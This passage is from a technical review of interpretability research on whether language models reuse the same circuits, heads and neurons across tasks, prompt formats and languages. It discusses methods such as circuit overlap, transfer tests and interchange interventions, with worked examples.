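Larger models therefore also have specialized neurons. But disabling the neurons selected for one task also considerably harms performance on other tasks in the same domain, so these neurons seem to be specific to a kind of task rather than a single one. Replacing activations with averages or zero gave similar results.

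### The MLP backbone

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* examines more closely what all tasks share by comparing five "formal" tasks, which test the form of language, with five "functional" tasks, which test what people use language for. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and making plurals of invented words. The functional ones included indirect object identification and naming capital cities. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit of connections for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

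Every MLP block in a model appeared in all of its circuits. Nearly all the connections common to the ten circuits ran from one MLP block to another, even though attention heads are far more numerous, and these connections spanned the whole depth of the model. The researchers call this an "MLP backbone". They had expected that any shared components might be in the early layers, where models are thought to assemble words from tokens, but the backbone's spread across all layers counts against that idea.

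In a circuit made of connections, a block counts as included if even one of its connections is, so the finding doesn't mean that every block contributes much to every task.

This shared network made up at least half of every circuit, but even without it, the same pairs of tasks overlapped most. For example, the two tasks about countries and capitals remained the most similar. A shared network can therefore raise the overlap between tasks without explaining why some pairs overlap more than others.

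The researchers also tested whether formal and functional circuits overlapped only because all the tasks used language. They added arithmetic problems such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks, close to the median of 0.11 for the ten original tasks. Understanding sentences is therefore unlikely to account for most of the overlap.

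Sharing a backbone did not enable one circuit to do another's task. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, median faithfulness was 0.11 if the circuit's own task and the tested task were both formal, 0.14 if both were functional, and 0.01 to 0.05 if they came from different groups. These figures are all low, but a cluster analysis based on them separated the formal tasks from the functional ones, which a similar analysis based on overlap had failed to do. The backbone evidently has to work with other parts of the model that differ between tasks.

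### Three explanations for a shared core

Li and Subramani examined the shared components of one model, Llama-3.2-3B. The consensus circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. If each circuit had contained the same number of MLP blocks chosen at random, only about three blocks would have been in all six.

All three heads seem to have general roles. From the last token of the prompt, one puts 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker, so it probably contributes little at the last token. Another puts 74% on the body of the prompt, often on the tokens that matter for the task. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in indirect-object sentences. The third splits its attention between the marker and the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.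 This analysis used 16 prompts per task and didn't cover the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the core.

Li and Subramani suggest three reasons why circuits share components. MLP blocks may do work that every task relies on, such as turning tokens into useful representations. A component may also contain several unrelated features, because models represent more features than they have dimensions. Two tasks could then use the same block for different purposes. Finally, models may have learned general operations, such as looking up information earlier in the prompt, that they reuse on both purpose-built tasks and everyday text.

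These explanations predict different results when researchers ablate a shared component, or just the neurons within it that one task uses:

| Explanation | Ablating the whole component | Ablating only the neurons that task A uses |
|---|---|---|
| Common infrastructure | Harms all tasks and ordinary text | Harms all tasks and ordinary text |
| Unrelated features in one component | Harms every task with a feature there | Harms mainly task A |
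| A general operation | Harms the tasks that need the operation | Harms those same tasks |

Researchers can only tell infrastructure from a general operation if some of the tasks don't require that operation. If all six tasks involve looking something up in the prompt, a head that does the lookup will seem to be infrastructure.

The much larger specificity gaps for neurons fit the second explanation, since most of a model's MLP blocks are in several tasks' circuits but the important neurons within them differ by task. That explanation seems incomplete, though. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks by 26–31%, so some of those neurons probably serve several tasks.

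Attention heads require a different approach because their work isn't divided among MLP neurons. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare the directions that two tasks use within the same component. They calculate how small changes to the component's weights would affect each task, and find the few directions that account for most of the effect. When each task has a single direction, their measure of agreement is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0.5 at 45° and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then give more weight to components that matter for both tasks.

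Researchers who studied 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M found that attention heads in early layers were broadly universal, while later layers contained circuits for narrower families of tasks. They chose the families in advance, so the method can't discover an unexpected grouping by itself. Their check against chance is also easy to pass, because it compares the tasks' directions with random ones. The parts of a GPT-2 Small head that they analyse contain 98,304 weights, and random directions in a space that large are almost exactly perpendicular. A stricter baseline would be the agreement between tasks that should have nothing in common. Even strong agreement would only show that two tasks depend on the same weights in a similar way. To find out whether the component does the same job in both tasks, researchers would need to swap its internal states between them.

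## Separating the task from its wording

Prompts for a single task often look alike, so the units that recur across them may respond to the wording instead of the task. Similar wording can also make two different tasks appear to share a mechanism. In the Galactica experiment, for instance, shared vocabulary could explain the overlap between medical imaging and pathology.

### Surface features that create overlap

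A surface feature is a property of a prompt's form that doesn't define the task. These are the most common ones:

| Surface feature | How it could make two tasks overlap |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both sets of prompts contain first names, which activate units that detect names. |
| Format | Both use "Q:" and "A:", so both need heads that find the current question. |
| Answer type | Both call for a number, so both use units that make digits more likely. |
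| Length | All the prompts have ten tokens, so units that depend on distance behave alike. |
| Word position | The key word always comes first, so both tasks use heads that attend there. |

Surface features can also hide a mechanism that two patterns share. A model might add the same way for "7 + 2 =" and "Seven plus two is" but use different units to read the numbers and write the answer.

### A crossed design

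A crossed design uses every task in every format, so that researchers can measure the effect of each separately. Here is a small example:

| | Symbols | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 + 2 = | Seven plus two is |
| Subtraction | 7 − 2 = | Seven minus two is |

For each of the four combinations, a researcher draws two independent samples of prompts and runs the same search on each. The eight resulting patterns form 28 pairs. Suppose the average Jaccard indices are as follows:

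| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Different task | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The effect of sharing a task is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of sharing a format is the average difference between the columns:

task effect = [(0.60 − 0.40) + (0.45 − 0.35)] / 2 = 0.15

format effect = [(0.60 − 0.45) + (0.40 − 0.35)] / 2 = 0.10

Sharing a task therefore raises the overlap slightly more than sharing a format does. But sharing a task raises it by 0.20 when the format is the same and by 0.10 when the format differs, which suggests that some units are specific to one task in one format, such as adding numbers written as digits. The 0.10 figure is more relevant to a claim about addition in general.

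Patterns that share neither task nor format have an index of 0.35, which includes the effects of chance, the core that all tasks use, and any surface features that the researcher didn't vary. The index of 0.45 between the two versions of addition is therefore weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it might seem to someone who compared only those two.

The 0.60 must come from independent samples. A pattern compared with itself always scores 1, and using that value would raise the task effect to 0.35 and the format effect to 0.30. Samples that share some prompts cause a smaller error of the same kind, because both patterns then reflect the quirks of those prompts. Each sample should also use new names and numbers, since reusing them in two combinations gives those combinations shared vocabulary.

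If the search uses patching, the corrupted prompts should change the same thing in every combination. Otherwise a difference between the corrupted prompts will look like an effect of format.

A crossed design separates only the features it varies independently. Switching an addition problem from symbols to words changes both the vocabulary and the answer type, so the researcher would need another format, such as "7 plus 2 =", to tell their effects apart. Some features are hard to separate from the task. Translation into French normally needs a French answer, for example, although a multiple-choice format can give every task the same answer type, a letter.

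### Same task, different wording

Most studies keep the task fixed and change only the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. In entity binding, it reads which box each object is in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and must say what one box contains. The variants differed in complexity (such as the number of people), syntax (such as word order) or domain (such as "Person X" instead of "Mary"). Not all of them change only the wording, because adding a third person also makes the problem harder.

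The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models and kept the top 5% of edges. They then compared variants that differed in one respect, testing each circuit on the other variant's prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness of the variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the other variant's circuit

A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from resampling the test prompts. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants:

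| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Rewording affected some tasks more than others. Every sequence-completion circuit transferred in both directions, but few indirect-object circuits did.

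A circuit's faithfulness can depend heavily on the position of the word to be recalled. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall the last of eight items, the circuit found on such prompts had a faithfulness of 0.93, but the circuit for recalling the first item scored only 0.27. On first-item prompts, the last-item circuit scored 1.22, higher than the first-item circuit's 0.80. The last-item circuit may contain everything the model needs to recall the first item and more, or the model may use two mechanisms that partly overlap.

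The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X". But some failures were small. In Qwen, the last-item circuit scored 0.92 on prompts about the fourth item, which counted as a failure because those prompts' own circuit scored 0.98. The threshold allows only for variation in the test prompts. A second circuit found on fresh prompts of the same variant might fall short by a similar amount, so the counts probably overstate how often the model changes its mechanism. A drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is much harder to explain this way.

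Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. Circuits found on separate halves of one variant's data had a Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random circuits. The median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an index of 0.35, but each was about as faithful on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts.

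Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had indices of 0.60 to 0.76, above the ceiling of 0.58. This may be because the prompts for different positions appear to reuse the same lists of items, so the samples weren't independent.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

It might seem that mixing many wordings in one dataset would produce a circuit that doesn't depend on any of them. Rai and colleagues show why this may not work. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they first confirmed that addition and entity binding need different circuits, then searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two:

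| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks because the search combined two mechanisms rather than finding a common one. Among its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. This could not be seen from the faithfulness scores. When the researchers used EAP instead of EAP-IG, however, the mixed circuit mostly described addition, scoring 0.71 on that task and 0.08 on entity binding.

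A circuit found on a mixture of formats could likewise be several format-specific circuits combined. It is safer to look for a circuit in each format separately and then check which edges recur.

When researchers don't know which differences in wording matter, they can use the scores for individual prompts to look for groups. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by their highest-scoring edges and searched for a circuit in each cluster. For all seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants, although the researchers had set the number of clusters themselves. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

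Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends to a particular token. It removes contributions from earlier components, one direction at a time, until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions are the "signals" that caused the head to attend there.

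Circuits for indirect object identification clustered by prompt format, much like the template clusters that Wu and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. ACC++ doesn't use corrupted prompts, so differences in how researchers corrupted each format can't explain the clusters. The clusters depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia 160M. Name order also affected how well circuits transferred between prompts in GPT-2 Small. On prompts beginning "When John and Mary", a circuit found on prompts beginning "When Mary and John" scored 0.52, while the circuit found on the "When John and Mary" prompts themselves scored 0.85.

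### Instructions and examples

Replacing examples of a task with an instruction is a much larger change. "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" and "The capital city of Japan is" share little except the word "Japan" and the right answer.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies "lexical task heads", which are attention heads whose outputs describe the task when translated into the model's vocabulary. On antonym prompts, such a head might produce "opposite" or "reverse". A head qualified if, in at least 10% of the prompts, its ten strongest words included at least one from a list of terms for the task. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

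The example prompts never name the task, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. But related tasks also shared many of these heads, and a list of heads doesn't show what each one contributes. One head produced words for cities on capital-city prompts and words for companies on prompts about who makes a product.

The researchers therefore also tested the heads' outputs by giving the model a bare prompt such as "Japan:" and inserting the heads' average activations from prompts that specified the task. Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but those from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for only part of the model's performance, from 10% to 90% depending on the task.

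Function vectors, which can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't specify, give a different result. Researchers construct one from example prompts as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of the task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.
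4. Select the heads with the highest scores across many tasks, and add up their averages for the task of interest:

function vector = Σ over the selected heads of (average output on the task's prompts)

They usually add this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure to instructions. They replaced each instruction with unrelated text or an instruction for another task, whereas the original procedure shuffled answers. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the two prompt styles shared only seven of their 20 highest-scoring heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

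Four shared heads give a Jaccard index of 4/36, or 0.11. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average. The two prompt styles therefore rely on mostly different heads, but share about ten times as many as chance would predict. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information, but in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

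The gap between 73% and 4 out of 20 overstates the disagreement between the studies, because they select heads in different ways. Lexical task heads produce words that describe the task, whereas function-vector heads have the largest effect on the answer. Davidson and colleagues also used different corrupted prompts for each style, which could identify different heads even if the model used one mechanism for both. Most likely, a model has some common representation of a task, but the heads with the strongest effects depend on how the prompt presents it.

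### A crossed test of function vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, combined each of seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, with each of three formats: English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations and tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They selected one set of function-vector heads using all the formats, so any difference between vectors could come only from the heads' outputs. The vectors varied much more with format than with concept. For a single concept, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

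The researchers then looked for heads that group prompts by concept, whatever their format. For each head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then correlated these values with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for all other pairs. None of the five heads with the highest correlations was among the top five function-vector heads in any model. The top 20 heads by each measure had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

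The researchers call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors are expected to cluster by concept, since the researchers chose the heads on that basis. A better test is whether vectors from different formats have the same effect on new prompts. The table shows which token each antonym vector promoted most when Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty", and by how many percentage points.

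| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The French function vector promotes a French antonym, and the multiple-choice function vector promotes punctuation. These results come from one prompt, but concept vectors also had more consistent effects than function vectors across the wider set of tests.

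Concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept, so they can strengthen a task but not introduce one. The heads that best follow the concept are therefore not the ones that activation patching identifies as most important. A researcher who selects heads only by their effect could conclude that the model has no format-independent representation of antonyms, when other heads contain one.

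### Different content, same form

The opposite approach is to test whether units respond to form even when the content changes. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small exploratory study on the forum LessWrong, compared syntax with topic using sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. It used 688 short texts on seven topics, most of them in three forms. For example, a mathematical statement could appear in symbols or in prose.

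The study identified "specialist" features that were much more active on one topic and form than on other texts, then compared the specialists for different forms of the same topic. Across 19 pairs, the average Jaccard index was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared no specialists. But when the study compared all of a text's feature activations, texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different topics. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarities were about 0.5 and 0.14, respectively.

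The study concludes that specialists detect syntax while the representation as a whole follows topic. The low overlap shows that most specialists don't respond to a topic in all its forms. It is weaker evidence that they respond to syntax, because showing that would require finding the same specialists when the topic changes and the form stays the same. The forms weren't consistent enough to test this cleanly. They were code and pseudocode for Python, and French, German and Spanish for the non-English texts. The study also compares the overlap with a perfect score of 1 instead of with the overlap between two samples of the same topic and form.

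Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the same contrast with much better matched sentences in a peer-reviewed paper, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They used DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They created about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases that had the same meaning but usually a different structure.

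To test whether the model represents the two members of each pair similarly, the researchers put one member in set A and the other in set B. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour within its own set, then checked how close the partners of those two sentences were in the other set. The score is 1 if the partners are always nearest neighbours too and 0 if the sets are unrelated.

When the researchers joined the vectors for the last six tokens end to end, sentences with the same structure scored above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and random pairs scored 0 throughout. The model therefore represents both structure and meaning in many of its layers, and a unit's activity could depend on either.

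The researchers also tried to remove each kind of information separately. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same structure to get a vector S, then removed the part of a sentence's vector X that lay in that direction:

new vector = X − [(X · S) / |S|²] × S

For instance, if X is (3, 4) and S is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4). Removing the direction of S greatly reduced the similarity between sentences with the same structure. Using the average for a different structure generally reduced it less. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages. Removing this meaning direction barely affected the similarity due to structure, but removing the structure direction had a larger effect on the similarity due to meaning.

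Structure and meaning are therefore partly separable, but the experiment examined whole vectors and didn't identify which units carry either kind of information. The two studies' results also differ on which layers reflect meaning. The LessWrong study found clustering by topic only in the final layer of Gemma 2 9B, while Acevedo and colleagues found meaning most clearly in the middle layers, including in Gemma 3 12B.

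### The same task in different languages

Translation changes nearly all of a prompt's vocabulary. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used translation to study subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and six models. Their prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model had to supply the verb form. They patched each attention head between prompts with different pronouns, then correlated the heads' absolute scores between pairs of languages within the same model.

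In 24 of the languages, the verb changed with the pronouns tested. The important heads were in similar places across these languages, including ones that aren't closely related. In the four languages whose verbs didn't change, the locations of the important heads were much less similar to those in the 24. English has a distinct form only for the third person singular ("she speaks"), and its important heads matched those of the 24 languages more closely when the prompt called for that form.

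The format was the same in every language, so it can't by itself explain why languages with agreement resemble each other more. But the heads' scores in the other four languages may correlate weakly just because they are mostly noise, since patching has little effect on the answer when the verb doesn't change with the pronoun. The similarity among the 24 languages is therefore the stronger finding, and it suggests that these heads respond to grammar rather than to particular words.

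Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages divided their attention in similar ways, with an average similarity of 0.93. This figure is weak evidence of similarity because they measured only attention to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and most attention went to "everything else". Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which they describe as a stark contrast, would have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

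Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification in four languages and found that the model reused components such as attention heads, but the signals passed between them were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

Language has a strong effect on which parts of a mixture-of-experts model are active. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) reports both a ceiling and a chance level for the overlap between languages:

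| Comparison | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one language's data | 0.95 |
| Spanish and French | 0.741 |
| English and Chinese | 0.243 |
| Random sets | 0.011 |

The overlap in active experts between Spanish and French is 78% of the way from chance to the ceiling, compared with only 25% for English and Chinese. These figures don't show which experts are necessary, so a model could still use a few of the same experts for the essential steps in every language.

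### When patterns follow the task

The evidence doesn't support a single answer for all patterns, even within one model.

| Change to the prompt | Follows the task | Follows the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing or word position | Circuits for sequence completion and for differently phrased addition questions | Many circuits for entity binding and indirect objects |
| Instructions instead of examples | Lexical task heads | Most function-vector heads |
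| Multiple choice instead of open questions | Heads selected for grouping prompts by concept | Function vectors |
| Language | The location of agreement heads, where verbs change with the subject | Many signals between heads, and most active experts for distant languages |

The findings disagree partly because of how researchers select units. Lexical task heads and concept heads follow the task partly because researchers looked for heads that represent it. The level of detail also matters, because a head can appear in the patterns for two wordings but send different information in each.

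Most of these studies vary the wording of a task but don't compare different tasks in the same wording. They can show that wording matters, but not whether it matters more than the task. Until a circuit has passed a test that varies both, it is more accurate to name the templates along with the task, as in "the circuit for indirect object identification in these templates."

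## Testing whether two patterns carry out the same computation

Overlap shows which units two patterns share, but not what those units do. This is not enough to conclude from high overlap that the model does both tasks in the same way, or from low overlap that it has a separate mechanism for each.

The overlap between two circuits doesn't always show whether they carry out the same computation. An attention head that copies whichever word earlier heads have marked will appear in the circuits for two tasks even if the earlier heads mark the word by unrelated rules. Circuits may also differ when the computation is the same, because a model can have redundant heads that each copy a word. If a search keeps a different one for each task, the circuits will have no heads in common, although the model copies words in the same way in both.

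### Shared heads in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same attention heads for two apparently unrelated tasks, indirect object identification and Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt contains a solved example followed by a question such as "On the table there is a blue pencil, a black bowl and a yellow mug. What color is the pencil?"

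The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change in one head reach only a chosen destination, such as the output or another head. They found the heads that directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model. The two circuits work in similar ways:

| Step | Indirect objects | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Some heads notice that "John" occurs twice. | Mostly the same heads notice that "pencil" occurs twice. |
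| Guide the copying | Three inhibition heads steer attention away from "John". | Three other heads pass on which object the question is about. |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary". | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue". |
| Suppress a wrong answer | A negative mover head makes "John" less likely. | This head has little effect. |

The indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would have an index of about 0.04. General-purpose components can't explain most of the overlap either, because a circuit for completing a range of years had 18 components, of which only three were in the indirect-object circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit.

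GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but it chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. Replacing their outputs slightly improved the model's answers.

The researchers therefore tried to repair the circuit. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours:

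| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

With 1,000 prompts, the full repair corrected 441 of the model's 504 mistakes and introduced no new ones.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. On indirect objects, the inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. After the repair, the mover heads likewise paid less attention to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition and mover heads can therefore work together in the same way on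 both tasks, although the unmodified model uses this mechanism poorly on Colored Objects.

The overlap was weaker in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the top indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both. A head can therefore have the same function in two tasks without being among the most important heads for both. The 78% figure comes from one model, and we can't assume that other models share heads to the same extent.

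### The same head with different input

A head that does the same job on every prompt can still depend on different information from one prompt to another. Franco and colleagues found that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small copies the right name whether it comes first or second. When the answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. It can't do this when the answer comes first, and instead relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

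The signals reaching the head at the last token had a negative cosine similarity between the two name orders. The descriptions of these signals are tentative because a language model wrote and checked them, but the measured difference doesn't depend on the descriptions.

Comparing only where heads attend could miss a change in computation, because attention doesn't show what led a head to a token or what it copied from there. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compared attention on ordinary indirect-object prompts and on variants that repeat the answer's name. In the isolated circuit, most heads changed their attention by less than 0.05, though one inhibition head clearly changed more. Several heads, particularly the name movers, changed more when the whole model was running. Isolating a circuit can therefore hide changes in how its heads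 behave in the whole model.

### Running one task's circuit on another

A transfer test runs one task's circuit on another task, so it measures what the circuit can do instead of what it contains. Hanna and colleagues compared transfer with overlap for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. They divided each circuit's faithfulness on a task by the faithfulness of that task's own circuit, so a score of 1 means the circuit works as well as the task's own.

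Transfer had a correlation of 0.86 with the overlap in components and 0.83 with the overlap in edges. As expected, circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeeded, but moderate overlap was much less informative. The circuits for naming the country a capital belongs to and naming the category a word belongs to had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar index, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

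The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it on other tasks. Hanna and colleagues also tried directed containment, but it still made some pairs of tasks look more similar than the transfer tests did.

Overlap can be misleading even for a single task. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the published indirect-object circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. A circuit can have nearly all the right components but lack a necessary connection. Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap.

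A circuit may score well on faithfulness for a second task because it contains a separate mechanism for that task, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding did in the experiment by Rai and colleagues. Two small circuits that each work on the other's task are therefore better evidence of a common mechanism than one large circuit that works on both.

### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention tests more directly whether two tasks use information in the same way. Researchers first hypothesize what one part of an internal state represents. They then copy that part from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and check whether the output changes as predicted.

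Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used this method to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To test whether part of the state represents the starting month, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt about six months after October and save its state at the last token.
2. Run it on a target prompt about two months after April, and replace only the part of the state thought to represent the month.
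3. Check whether the answer changes from June to December, which is two months after October.

The replacement in step 2 is

new state = target state + P(source state − target state)

where P keeps only the chosen part. If the target state is (3, 4), the source state is (7, 1) and the first number represents the month, the new state is (3, 4) + (4, 0) = (7, 4). The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

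Swaps of the starting month almost always succeeded just before the MLP block in layer 18, but their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it. This suggests that the block had already combined the starting month with the number of months to add.

Feucht and colleagues then swapped states between different tasks. If the model answers the August question by adding 6 and 8, its state should represent 14, as it does for "6 + 8 =". Moving the part of the state that represents 14 from the addition prompt to a question about months should then produce "February", the 14th month when January is counted as the first. At layer 18, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. Swaps from month questions to addition prompts produced the predicted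 sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

Some month questions have the same answer but different sums. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, for example, but moving the states from these questions into addition prompts produced different numbers. The state at this layer therefore contains the sum, which the model later converts to a month. Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that help with the addition on all the tasks. In this case, the shared units do reflect a shared computation, but the swaps were needed to show this.

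Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied seven similar tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each task involved moving one or two steps forwards or backwards through a cycle, such as the days of the week or the notes of a scale. The neuron circuits for these tasks overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.12. For each pair of tasks, the researchers ran the model on one task, set the neurons in the other task's circuit to zero, and then gave those neurons the activations they have on the other task.

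restoration = (score with the transplant − score after ablation) / (original score − score after ablation)

The score is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of a wrong answer. If ablation lowers the score from 4 to 1 and the transplant raises it back to 3, the restoration is 2/3. Transplants from prompts that required the same step, such as two forwards, restored 0.65 more than transplants from prompts that required a different step. One task's circuit can therefore supply information that another task can use, even when the two tasks' circuits share few neurons.

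This is weaker evidence of a common operation than it seems. The activations went back into the same neurons they came from, so the second task must depend on those neurons as well. The overlap may be low partly because the search left them out of the second task's circuit. The neurons might also represent the answer's position in the cycle rather than the step, since prompts that start at a similar point and take the same step usually end at a similar point. A transplant with the same end point but a different step would help distinguish these explanations.

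### How redundancy produces different circuits

Models often have more than one way to compute an answer. In GPT-2 Small, for example, backup name mover heads compensate when researchers ablate the main ones. They call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect.

Redundancy can make a search very sensitive to small differences between prompts. Suppose either of two edges, X and Y, is enough for a task, and ACDC tests X first. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than 0.001.

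| Prompts | Change from removing X | What ACDC does |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 0.0009 | Removes X, then keeps Y because no other route remains |
| Rare words | 0.0011 | Keeps X, then removes Y because X is enough |

The resulting circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, although both edges work for all the prompts. This is a form of the non-identifiability problem in which slightly changing the prompts affects which of several adequate circuits the search returns.

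### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether this happens in real language models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, then the same five words again. The model had to continue with the target word. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A control condition mixed words from all four bands.

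They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits, with these average Jaccard indices:

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
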